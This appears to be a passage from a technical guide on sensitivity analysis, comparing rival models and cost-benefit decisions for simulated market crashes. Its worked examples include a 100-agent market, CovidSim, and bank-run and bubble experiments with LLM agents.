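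*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the output could vary. For example, uncertainty analysis might show that the price could fall by 3% to 13%, and sensitivity analysis might show that most of that range comes from the size of the shock.

### List what could vary

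Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, set out a procedure with six steps. For a simulated crash it would run as follows:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the size of the fall.
2. Choose the goal, such as ranking the assumptions or finding out which ones act together.
3. List the assumptions to vary. Some are numbers, such as how far a sale moves the price. Others are structural choices, such as whether agents can see one another's orders.
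4. Choose a method, which determines the combinations of assumptions to run.
5. Give each number a range and each structural choice a list of alternatives.
6. Run the combinations, attribute the variation in the output to the assumptions, and present the results.

Modellers often leave structural choices out of sensitivity analysis because these choices have no natural scale. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the alternatives as labelled options and run every combination. Their example is the Garbage Can Model, a simulation of decision-making in organisations in which people, problems and ready-made solutions move around and a decision happens when they meet. They varied seven numbers and three structural choices, and ran each of the 11,664 combinations 100 times.

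How often the simulated organisation solved its problems depended most on a structural assumption, whether a hierarchy limited which problems could come up in which decisions. An analysis that varied only the numerical parameters would have missed this. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge the possible objection that they gave most of those parameters fairly narrow ranges, which would make the structural choices look more important.

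Borgonovo and colleagues cite a survey of two journals in which more than three quarters of the agent-based modelling papers from 2009 and 2010 included no serious sensitivity analysis.

### Vary one assumption at a time

The most common method is to start from a base case and change one assumption at a time, resetting each before changing the next. In the 100-agent market, suppose the modeller doesn't know whether bad news will lower the price by 2% or 3%, or whether 85 of the agents share a 4% selling limit. The table gives the total fall in each case.

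| Shock | Separate limits | Shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 3% | 5.1% | 13.0% |

She takes the calm case, a 2% shock with separate limits, as her base. Changing only the limits leaves the fall at 3.1%, and changing only the shock raises it to 5.1%. She would conclude that sharing a limit makes no difference and that the worst fall is about 5%, because she never changed both together, which produces a 13% fall. The two assumptions interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Changing one assumption at a time from a single base case can't reveal an interaction.

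Changing one input at a time misses more combinations as the number of inputs grows, as Saltelli and colleagues show with geometry. If three inputs can each vary between two extremes, their possible combinations fill a cube with the base case at its centre. Changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points it reaches lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space, so more than 99.75% of the combinations remain unexplored. An emergent failure that needs several conditions at once will usually be near a corner.

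Modellers like changing one input at a time because they know what caused any change they see. Some are also put off changing many inputs together because it makes a program more likely to crash or misbehave. Saltelli and colleagues consider this an advantage, since varying everything at once usually exposes a programming error.

In *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016) compared several methods on a simulation of agents harvesting a renewable resource and found that none gave a complete picture. They recommend starting with an extended version of one-at-a-time testing because it helps to uncover the model's mechanisms. In the 100-agent market, the modeller could increase the shock in small steps, once with separate limits (version A) and once with the shared limit (version B).

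| Shock | Total fall, version A | Total fall, version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2.4% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 2.5% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| 2.6% | 4.3% | 12.6% |

In version B, the fall jumps from 3.9% to 12.5% because, after a 2.5% shock, the fifteenth sale brings the total fall to exactly 4%, and the other 85 agents then sell together. Testing only 2% and 3% shocks would show that the shared limit can cause a crash, but not the smallest shock that causes one.

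### Morris screening

Morris screening, named after the statistician Max Morris, also changes one input at a time, but from many starting points. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, describe it as a way to sort a large number of inputs cheaply. The modeller divides each input's range into a few levels, picks a random combination and runs it. She then changes one input by a fixed step Δ, runs the model again, and records the elementary effect:

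elementary effect = (new output − old output) / Δ

She continues from there until she has changed every input once, and does this from r random starting points in total. With d inputs, this takes r(d + 1) runs. Iooss and Lemaître cite a recommendation that r be between 4 and 10.

For each input she calculates μ\*, the average size of the elementary effects, ignoring sign so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. She also calculates σ, the standard deviation of the effects. If σ is close to zero, the input has the same effect everywhere. If σ is about as large as μ\*, the effect depends on the other inputs or on the input's own level.

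In the 100-agent market, sharing a limit adds nothing to the fall after a 2% shock and 7.9 points after a 3% shock, so its μ\* and σ are both 3.95. The larger shock adds 2 points with separate limits and 9.9 points with a shared one, so its μ\* is 5.95 and its σ is 3.95. Screening therefore shows that sharing matters and that its effect depends on something else, neither of which the one-at-a-time test from the calm case could show.

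Iooss and Lemaître demonstrate the method on a simple eight-input model of a river and a dyke. With r = 5, it took 45 runs and showed that three of the inputs, including the river's width, hardly affected the result. They fixed those three and studied the other five more closely.

Screening is more likely to discard an important assumption when the failure is rare. Suppose sharing a limit matters in only 5% of the combinations of the other inputs. Ten random starting points would all miss its effect about 60% of the time, and the modeller would then discard the assumption that causes the crash. Starting some of the repetitions from extreme conditions can reduce this risk.

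### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The modeller first gives each input a probability distribution. If Y is the output and Xᵢ is one of the inputs, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

E(Y | Xᵢ) is the average output when Xᵢ has a given value and everything else varies. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if she learned the true value of Xᵢ. The total index is

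Sₜᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ means all the inputs except Xᵢ. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if she learned everything except Xᵢ. The total index includes the input's interactions with the others, and the first-order index does not.

Suppose the four cases in the 100-agent market are equally likely. The average fall is 6.075% and the variance is 16.65. The average fall is 4.1% with separate limits and 8.05% with a shared limit. The first-order index for sharing is the variance of these two averages, 3.9, divided by the total variance, which gives 23%. The total index uses the variance that sharing causes when the shock is held fixed. After a 2% shock, sharing makes no difference, so the variance is zero. After a 3% shock, the fall is 5.1% with separate limits and 13% with a shared limit, so the variance is 15.6. These two variances average 7.8,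 or 47% of the total.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shock | 53% | 77% |
| Shared limit | 23% | 47% |

The remaining 23% of the variance comes from the interaction. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each includes the interaction.

These percentages depend heavily on the probabilities. If the chance of a 3% shock is one in ten instead of one in two, the first-order index for sharing drops to 3%, but its total index is still 33%. A modeller who looked only at first-order indices would dismiss one of the two causes of the crash as negligible. Failures of this kind often have rare triggers, so modellers should always calculate the total index as well.

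The shares of variance also depend on the output she chooses. If she asks whether the price falls by more than 10%, and all four cases are again equally likely, the shock, the shared limit and their interaction each account for a third of the variance. In Iooss and Lemaître's river model, the inputs hardly interact when the output is how far the water rises above the dyke. But when the output is the cost in euros, which does not rise in proportion to the water level, the year's peak flow accounts for 36% of the variance by itself and 48% with its interactions.

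Whether an input deserves more research depends on whether the modeller can learn more about it, as well as on its index. The shock has the highest index in the table, but nobody can find out in advance how bad next year's news will be. The modeller should instead ask the agents' owners whether their agents share a limit.

### Choose a method that the budget allows

To estimate the indices, the modeller draws two random samples of n combinations each. For every input, she makes another set by copying the first sample and replacing that input's values with those from the second. With d inputs, this takes n(d + 2) runs. The table applies the formulas to thirteen inputs, one for each kind of choice that Ye and colleagues list for LLM simulations. The last column allows for 30 random seeds per combination.

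| Method | Combinations | With 13 inputs | With 30 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, two alternatives per input | 2d + 1 | 27 | 810 |
| Morris screening, r = 10 | r(d + 1) | 140 | 4,200 |
| Every combination of two values | 2ᵈ | 8,192 | 245,760 |
| Sobol indices, n = 1,000 | n(d + 2) | 15,000 | 450,000 |

The 450,000 runs in the last row would need more than 11 billion LLM decisions, at 25,000 per run as in the calibration example. Even this sample may be too small, because Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes a COVID-19 model for which researchers needed more than 10,000 runs to analyse two to four of its 14 parameters.

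One-at-a-time testing is best for studying a single mechanism, and Morris screening is best for sorting dozens of inputs when each run takes a lot of computing time. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) cites evidence that screening results agree well with total Sobol indices. Sobol indices are most useful for the few inputs that remain after screening, or for rule-based models, which run quickly.

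A surrogate, a fast approximation of the model also used in calibration, can further reduce the number of runs needed. Iooss and Lemaître fitted a surrogate to 100 runs of the river model, and the indices they calculated from it were within about 17% of those from 70 million runs of the model itself. But a smooth surrogate can hide a jump. A straight line fitted to version B's results at shocks of 2% and 3% would predict a fall of about 8% after a 2.5% shock, but version B never produces a fall between 4% and 12.5%.

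### CovidSim's 940 parameters

In March 2020, CovidSim, an Imperial College London model that simulates individual people and their contacts, helped persuade the UK government to try to suppress COVID-19. In 2021, researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published an analysis of how uncertain its predictions were. They counted 940 parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 of them in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that turned out to matter.

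Testing every combination of two values for each of 19 inputs would have taken more than half a million runs. The researchers instead used a method that starts with very few values of each input and adds more only where the results change. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, which differed in how fast the virus spread and how readily the government imposed restrictions.

Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before infected people isolated. Interactions among the 19 parameters accounted for roughly a fifth of the variance in the first scenario and a tenth in the second.

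The model amplified the uncertainty in its inputs. The standard deviation of an input averaged about 20% of its mean, while that of predicted deaths was 61% of the mean in the scenario with stricter control and 39% in the less strict one, or about three times and twice as high. In the less strict scenario, deaths reached 50,000 after about 600 days with the standard settings, but in fewer than 200 days with other plausible settings.

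Even these wide ranges did not match the recorded UK deaths well in either scenario. The researchers concluded that varying the parameters was not enough, because the scenario and the model's structure were also uncertain. They noted that the Imperial team had never claimed its settings would match deaths in the coming months. The team's main message was that the country would need several measures at once.

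### Traders that read the same commentary

An assumption that a modeller can easily make without noticing is that agents' mistakes are independent. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show what it hides. They divide each trader's order into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and the average correlation between any two traders' remainders is ρ, the variance of the average remainder across N traders is

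(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of traders grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated ρσ² at 0.010 and σ² at 0.021, which makes ρ about 0.48. With 100 traders, the variance is then about 0.0101. If the traders were independent, it would be about 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth as much. A simulation that draws each agent's mistakes independently sets ρ to zero, so ρ is one of the inputs to vary.

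The estimates come from seven LLMs that each responded to 64 trading scenarios, which varied in price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each LLM's response that the price gap explained and compared what was left. The remainders were more similar among more capable LLMs, and two LLMs from the same company were not detectably more alike than two from different companies. If LLMs from different companies really are as alike as those from the same company, buying from several companies would not be enough to make trading agents independent.

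The evidence for the link with capability is limited, because the seven LLMs form only 21 pairs and each LLM appears in six of them. Besides error, the remainder includes reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, which may be sensible, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge.

They then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. LLM traders replaced some or all of the noise traders, who place random orders. In one condition, every LLM trader saw eight pieces of mixed, generic commentary in each round, and the price stayed closer to the true value than it did with noise traders alone. In the other condition, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. The more LLM traders there were in this condition, the further the price was from the true value.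 With no noise traders left, the average error was five to seven times the error with noise traders alone.

The share of LLM traders and the quality of their information interact strongly. A modeller who took the mixed commentary as her base case and raised the share of LLM traders would have concluded that they stabilise the market.

Ross and colleagues ran three seeds per condition with each of three LLMs. That is probably enough to establish a fivefold difference, but not to find rare events.

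The result also depends heavily on the set-up. Traders who believed the commentary would sell until the price was well below the true value, so the experiment mainly shows that these LLMs tended to follow misleading advice that contradicted data they could see. Real commentary is rarely unanimous, and real traders don't all read the same eight pieces. Researchers could vary the share of traders who see the commentary and the share of it that is misleading to find out how much agreement a market can tolerate. Ross and colleagues also leave the effect of the number of traders for future work, so they have not yet tested the formula's main prediction in their simulated market.

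### Assumptions nobody varied and ranges chosen by guess

First-order and interaction indices always add up to 100%, even if the modeller has left out the assumption that matters most. Suppose she doesn't consider that agents might share a limit and gives each a separate one. Her two cases end in falls of 3.1% and 5.1%, and the shock accounts for all of the variance. The indices describe only the variation she allowed. To find missing assumptions, she needs people who know the real system, such as the agents' owners and the exchange's staff. She should also publish a list of everything she held fixed.

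Ranges can hide a failure in the same way. If the largest shock on record is 2.4% and she uses that as her upper limit, both indices for sharing will be exactly zero. It is better to widen the range until the failure appears, then report that with a shared limit, a shock of 2.5% or more causes a crash. That result doesn't depend on how likely she thinks such a shock is, and an exchange can compare it with the shocks it considers possible.

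Modellers also have reasons to choose convenient ranges. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's concern that a proper analysis often gives an inconveniently wide spread of results, which may tempt modellers to adjust the inputs until the output looks better. A modeller can make a crash look likely or impossible by widening or narrowing the ranges. When a model informs policy, Saltelli and colleagues advise checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty in its inputs. This is easier if the modeller publishes the ranges, with a reason for each, before the runs.

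The standard formulas also assume that the inputs vary independently, and in a crash they may not. Suppose a sale moves the price by 0.1 points after a 2% shock but by 0.2 points after a 3% shock, because buyers withdraw. If the modeller samples the shock and the price effect separately, a quarter of her runs will combine the 2% shock with the 0.2-point effect. In version A, that ends in a 22% fall, which the calm record rules out. Iooss and Lemaître call the analysis of dependent inputs an open problem. The simplest remedy is to build the link into the model, by letting the price effect grow with the size of the fall, and to vary the strength of that link instead.

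## Compare rival models and read their disagreement

Sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions a modeller thought of. Another team modelling the same market may think of others, so comparing the two models is one of the few ways to find out what the first modeller left out. A set of different models applied to the same question is called a model ensemble. Agreement within an ensemble can make a result more credible, and disagreement often shows what evidence to collect next.

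### Collect the results before anyone compares notes

For a simulated crash, the comparison could run as follows:

1. The organisers write down one question with a measurable answer, such as how far the price falls in a day after bad news takes 3% off it.
2. They give every team the same inputs, including the number of agents, their selling limits and price records from calm days. Each team lists whatever else it had to assume.
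3. Each team builds its model without seeing the others' code.
4. Each team submits its results, with a range, before seeing anyone else's. Some of the test cases should have known answers, and in some nobody should expect a crash.
5. The teams then compare results and swap parts of their models until they find what causes the differences.

Suppose three teams model version A of the 100-agent market, where the selling limits are spread out. Two assume that a sale always moves the price by 0.1 points, and report a fall of 5.1%. The third expects buyers to withdraw, uses 0.2 points, and reports a fall of 23%. If the third team had seen the other results first, it might have decided that 0.2 was too high and lowered it to 0.1. All three would then have reported 5.1%, and readers would have taken this as confirmation. Teams should still correct programming errors after the comparison, but publish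 the original results next to the corrected ones.

### When agreement counts as evidence

The best-known argument for trusting a result that several models share comes from the biologist Richard Levins, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model simplifies, so a result may come from a simplification rather than from the biology. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

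Michael Weisberg, a philosopher, turned this into a procedure in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). The researcher finds the result that the models share, looks for the common structure that produces it, and then changes the models to see when that structure stops producing the result. This supports the claim that a market with that structure will tend to produce that result if nothing else interferes. In the 100-agent market, the structure might be a large group of agents with the same limit, whose sales move the price. She would still need a survey to find out whether a real market has that structure.

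Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models all known to be false is not obviously evidence of anything. If one of the models were true, any result they all shared would have to be true. If none is true, the result may come from a mistaken assumption they all make. Parker examined the same problem in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). Climate models share some simplifications, and she concluded that the usual arguments from agreement did not show that a shared projection was likely to be true.

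How much agreement between models should raise confidence depends on whether the models are independent. In the earlier example of re-running a past crash, one success raised the modeller's estimate from 20% to 43%. Suppose a model's prediction of a crash in the real market would have the same effect on her estimate. Predictions from three independent models would raise it to 87%, but if the models share all their mistakes, the second and third add nothing and the estimate stays at 43%.

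Researchers can test for independence by listing the assumptions that all the models share, changing each one in every model, and checking whether the result holds. The two teams that agreed on 5.1% had both fixed the effect of a sale at 0.1 points, so their agreement was little more evidence than a single result. Researchers can also run the models on past days with known outcomes. If the models are wrong on the same days and in the same direction, their errors are correlated.

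### Ten LLMs may be worth fewer than two

Simulations of LLM agents are likely to do badly on such tests, because researchers build many of them on the same few LLMs. Even different LLMs tend to make similar mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. If the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, then n forecasters are worth

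n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A value of 1.4 for ten forecasters implies a ρ of about 0.68, and at that level no number of forecasters would be worth more than 1.5. With the correlation of 0.48 estimated earlier for seven trading LLMs, ten would be worth 1.9. Both figures describe forecasts and trades, so they are only a rough guide to how far whole simulations share errors.

The models in an ensemble are more independent of each other if at least one contains no LLM, for example one whose agents follow written rules. However, similar behaviour among simulated LLM agents can be realistic. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that real agents built on similar LLMs may also all sell at once.

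### Two kinds of AI investor in the same fund

*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested very different kinds of AI in the same simulated setting. It first appeared in 2025 and became a European Central Bank working paper in May 2026, though it does not represent the bank's views.

Fifty investors each hold one share in a mutual fund. Twenty never act, and the other thirty decide at the same time whether to redeem, meaning take their money out, or stay. Redeeming pays 1. The fund has to sell 1.25 worth of assets to pay out 1, because it sells in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, staying pays

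2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.65, staying pays 1.30 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 24 others do, and 0.85 if all 29 others do. Below a strength of 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, staying is best. In between, economic theory allows two stable outcomes: everyone redeems or nobody does.

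In another version of the game, the fund can default, and θ is the chance that it doesn't. If θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, staying pays 2 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, instead of a guaranteed 1.6. The average is the same, so investors who care only about average returns should behave as before.

Anand and colleagues gave the decisions to Q-learning programs, which learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds, and to thirty separate copies of the LLM DeepSeek R1, which read the rules and decided once.

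| Strength of the fund | Theory | Q-learning, no default risk | Q-learning, default risk | LLM, with or without default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (below 0.5) | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| Middling (0.5 to 0.77) | All or none redeem | All redeem below about 0.56, none above | Strong bias towards redeeming | Some redeem, fewer as strength rises |
| Strong (above 0.77) | None redeem | None redeem | Mass redemption up to about 0.85 | None redeem |

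The Q-learners switch at 0.56, the point where staying becomes the better choice for an investor who expects each of the others to stay with probability one half. Early in training, the others choose mostly at random.

Anand and colleagues explain the rush to redeem under default risk by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Each default lowers a Q-learner's estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. If the fund's strength is 0.8 and the estimate starts at its correct value of 1.6, five defaults in a row lower it to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance that any given five rounds all end in default is about 1 in 3,000, so this is very likely to happen at some point in a long training run. The investor then stays only when it experiments, which it does less and less often, so it has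 few chances to correct its estimate. As more investors redeem, staying does become less profitable. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) give a shorter account in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, where they point out that these investors settle on an outcome that harms them all, unlike colluding pricing algorithms, which benefit from theirs.

The LLM investors did the arithmetic correctly. For example, they worked out in their written reasoning that at a strength of 0.65 the two choices pay the same if 24 others redeem. They disagreed about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to choose the outcome best for the group, and stayed. Others expected caution, assumed each choice was equally likely, or planned for the worst, and redeemed. All thirty had the same prompt, and the researchers had set randomness to the minimum, so tiny numerical differences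 between runs were enough to change an investor's reasoning.

Giving each investor its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength removed most of this disagreement. The LLM investors now assumed every investor would redeem if its own reading was below a certain level, which theory puts at about 0.57. The number of redemptions matched the theory. With a true strength of 0.55 and readings that could be off by up to 0.05, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, because their readings differed. The Q-learners redeemed more often than the theory predicts when the readings were this inaccurate.

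The size of both effects depends on the set-up. When a defaulting fund still paid 0.75, with the average return unchanged, the Q-learners' switching point fell by about 0.2 and they no longer abandoned strong funds. Slower learning only delayed the rush to redeem. Fewer LLM investors redeemed when the prompt described the same choice without mentioning a fund. The LLM results come from a single model, so they can't show how another company's LLM would behave.

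### Bank runs with different LLMs

In a bank run, depositors withdraw because they expect others to, much like the investors in the ECB game. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated bank runs with seven LLMs. Fifteen depositors, all using the same LLM, decided in each of twelve rounds how likely they were to withdraw, and the bank failed if it ran out of cash or assets. In a related game, eight lenders whose loans came due at different times chose between demanding repayment and extending the loan. The institution in each game would survive if enough depositors kept their money in or enough lenders extended their loans. Each LLM played each game five times.

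| LLM | Bank failures | Borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-terra | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GLM | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MiniMax | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 27 of 35 (77%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |

The overall failure rate was 77%, but four of the seven LLMs had banks that always failed, while DeepSeek's never did. If all seven had a 77% failure rate, the chance that at least one would survive all five runs would be less than 1%, so the choice of LLM almost certainly matters. But five runs are too few to call DeepSeek safe, since even a 45% failure rate would produce no failures in five runs one time in twenty. DeepSeek also defaulted every time in the loan game, so a good record in one game does not carry over to a similar one.

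The same problem affects results about remedies. Letting depositors form coalitions whose members promised not to withdraw cut the average failure rate from 77% to 26%, but the bank with GPT-terra depositors still failed in all five runs. Because Fu and colleagues chose the bank's finances to make failure possible but avoidable, none of these rates estimates how often a real bank would fail.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates the March 2023 banking crisis with GPT-4.1 mini playing the depositors. In the simulation, as in reality, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and First Republic failed and a safer regional bank survived. This match is weak evidence for the model, because Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of SVB's decline and chose the withdrawal level at which each bank would fail.

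Replacing the LLM with a written formula was more informative. The tipping point stayed the same. Once bad news about SVB reached First Republic's depositors at a rate above about 0.10, First Republic failed in most runs. In this model, the tipping point seems to depend on the banks' finances and the links between depositors, and hardly at all on the LLM.

Rajan and Ruaño also compared their simulation with a standard theory of bank runs, and reported that the theory predicts withdrawals by more than 99% of SVB's depositors. But under the rule they give, depositors withdraw only if their reading of the bank's strength is below 0.251. Rajan and Ruaño put SVB's strength at 0.93, so almost nobody would withdraw. A rival model needs the same checks as the modeller's own, because an error in the rival may make her model look better than it is.

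### Asset markets with and without bubbles

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, recreated an earlier laboratory experiment with people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and each period's price is

(average forecast + 3) / 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the asset is worth. If everyone forecasts 300, the price is about 289, so optimistic forecasts nearly come true. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five of the six groups of people in the original experiment had produced one.

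In markets where all six agents used the same LLM, four of the 15 LLMs always produced bubbles, one did so in 40% of runs, and ten never did. Three of those ten, including Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. A researcher who tested only Gemini 3 Flash would have concluded that LLM traders stabilise markets, and one who tested only Qwen3-14B would have concluded the opposite.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different LLMs in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles when they traded with copies of themselves, but 26 of the 50 mixed markets had a bubble, partly because the stable LLMs adapted. In a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60, then predicted what the others would forecast and followed the trend. It earned more than they did and made the price swings worse.

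Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found bubbles in a market that worked differently. Their agents placed orders to buy and sell, and an auction set the price of a share worth 14. Ouyang and Sui tested 14 LLMs, and most markets had 20 agents using the same one. The bubbles grew when prompts encouraged biases, such as expecting recent trends to continue, and shrank when prompts discouraged those biases.

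Together, the two studies support the claim that some groups of LLM agents can produce bubbles, since the result doesn't depend on one way of setting the price. But the studies are not fully independent, because both adapt classic experiments that may be in the LLMs' training data, and both use markets with a single risky asset whose value never changes.

### Is the disagreement about the world or about the AI?

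The Q-learning and LLM results in the ECB study can both be right, each for a fund whose investors use that kind of AI. A regulator can find out which kind investors will use by asking them, and Anand and colleagues recommend requiring firms to disclose this. Settling a disagreement about whether buyers withdraw from a falling market, by contrast, requires studying buyers.

Researchers can find the source of a disagreement by running every team's agents in every team's market. If the outcome changes with the agents, the teams disagree about the AI, and if it changes with the market, they disagree about the world or how to represent it. Rajan and Ruaño replaced the agents and the tipping point stayed where it was. Fu and colleagues replaced the LLM and some banks stopped failing. DeepSeek's opposite results as a depositor and as a lender show that the outcome can also depend on the combination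 of agents and market.

Even if a regulator knew exactly which LLMs investors used, it couldn't predict how the market would behave by averaging the results for each one. For Saxena and colleagues' mixed market, averaging would have given bubbles a third of the time, but they occurred half the time. The regulator would have to simulate the actual mixture, and do so again whenever firms changed their LLMs. Real agents may also combine reasoning with learning from experience, which Anand and colleagues leave to future work.

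### Blackouts and an ocean current

Engineers have several tools for simulating cascading power failures, in which one line or power station disconnects and overloads others. Many of these tools simplify the calculation by holding voltage constant across the network, which makes them fast enough for thousands of runs. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 tested that simplification, because investigators for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that excessive voltage drove the cascade. More than 2 gigawatts (GW) of generation disconnected in under half a minute, voltage rose, and more power stations disconnected to protect their equipment. The Spanish government said that the grid lost about 15 GW, or 60% of national demand, in five seconds.

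A tool that assumes constant voltage can't reproduce this sequence. Ten such tools could agree that the network was safe, but their agreement would not be evidence about voltage. Engineers therefore need at least one tool in the ensemble that calculates voltage, even if it is too slow to run as often as the others.

Climate scientists face a similar problem with the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Most climate models simulate it weakening this century but not collapsing. In *Overlooked Possibility of a Collapsed Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation in Warming Climate* (2017), Wei Liu and colleagues argued that many models share an error in how the Atlantic gains and loses fresh water, which makes the circulation too stable. They corrected the error in one model and doubled its atmospheric carbon dioxide. The circulation collapsed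 after about 300 years, but it recovered in the uncorrected version.

More recent studies seem to conflict, partly because they define a shutdown differently. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) subjected 34 models to extreme warming or extra fresh water, and the current weakened but never stopped completely. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) followed simulations beyond 2100 and reported that the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions and 25% of runs with low emissions. A weak, shallow current can count as surviving in one study and as shut down in the other. The organisers of a comparison can avoid this by defining failure at the start.

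### What to report

For a simulated failure, readers need four things from a comparison:

- the result of each model separately, with the number of runs
- the full range, including models in which nothing went wrong
- how much of the range comes from the choice of AI, how much from assumptions about the rest of the system, and how much from chance differences between runs
- the assumptions that every model shares, because the range doesn't cover errors in those

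An average is misleading when the results fall into two groups instead of clustering around it. In the ECB game with default risk, at a strength of 0.8, the Q-learning investors would nearly all redeem and the LLM investors would all stay. The average is about 15 redemptions out of 30, which neither model predicts. The fund would have to sell 18.75 worth of assets to pay 15 investors and 37.5 to pay all 30. If it prepared for the average, it would have about half of what it needed if the Q-learning model were right, and would need none of it if the LLM model were right.

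## Decide whether the evidence justifies action

Rival models of a crash can leave a regulator with several probabilities and no good way to choose between them. Sometimes she doesn't have to choose, because every credible probability leads to the same decision once she considers how much damage the crash would do, how much of it a measure would prevent, and what the measure costs.

### When the expected saving exceeds the cost

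A measure is worth taking if

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the failure in a given year, L is the loss if it happens, s is the share of the loss that the measure would prevent, and C is what the measure costs each year. Dividing by L × s gives the threshold probability, C / (L × s), above which the measure pays for itself.

Suppose a crash would cost £1,000 million, and a limit on how fast agents can sell would prevent 30% of that loss but cost £10 million a year in slower trading. The threshold is 10 / (1,000 × 0.3), or 3.3%. If the exchange could provide the same protection for £1 million a year, perhaps by applying the limit only on days when the price is already falling, the threshold would be 0.33%.

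If the models' estimates of the probability range from 0.5% to 10%, the limit saves between £1.5 million and £30 million a year on average. The £1 million version is worth its cost under every model, but the £10 million version is worth its cost only if the probability is above 3.3%. Making a measure cheaper can therefore settle a disagreement about whether to act when more modelling would not.

The estimated share of losses prevented needs as much scrutiny as the probability, because it often comes from the same simulations. The regulator should also multiply the probability by the share within each model before averaging across models. Suppose one model gives a 10% chance of a crash that the limit would do nothing to stop, and another gives a 0.5% chance of a crash that it would make 60% smaller. The limit saves nothing under the first model and £3 million under the second, so if she finds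 them equally credible, the average saving is £1.5 million, too little to justify the £10 million version. If she averaged the probabilities and shares first, she would get 5.25% and 30%, and a saving of £15.75 million, which would wrongly seem to justify it.

The rule also treats one loss of £1,000 million as no worse than a hundred losses of £10 million. A central bank may disagree, since a single large loss can stop banks from lending. If the central bank counts the large loss as twice as bad, the threshold for the £10 million version halves to about 1.7%.

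### When nobody can defend a probability

The range from 0.5% to 10% covers only the estimates of existing models, and the true probability of a failure that has never occurred may lie outside it. Requiring a measure to pay for itself under every model also means that a single model can rule it out. Adding a model with an estimate of 0.1% would cut the lowest expected saving to £0.3 million, and even the £1 million version would fail. A model should therefore count only if it passes the tests in the earlier sections.

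Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed another approach called robust decision making. Its aim is to find a measure that does acceptably well whichever model is right:

1. List the possible measures, including doing nothing.
2. Work out how each one performs under every credible model.
3. Find the conditions under which each measure does badly.
4. Use those conditions to improve the measures, then compare them again.

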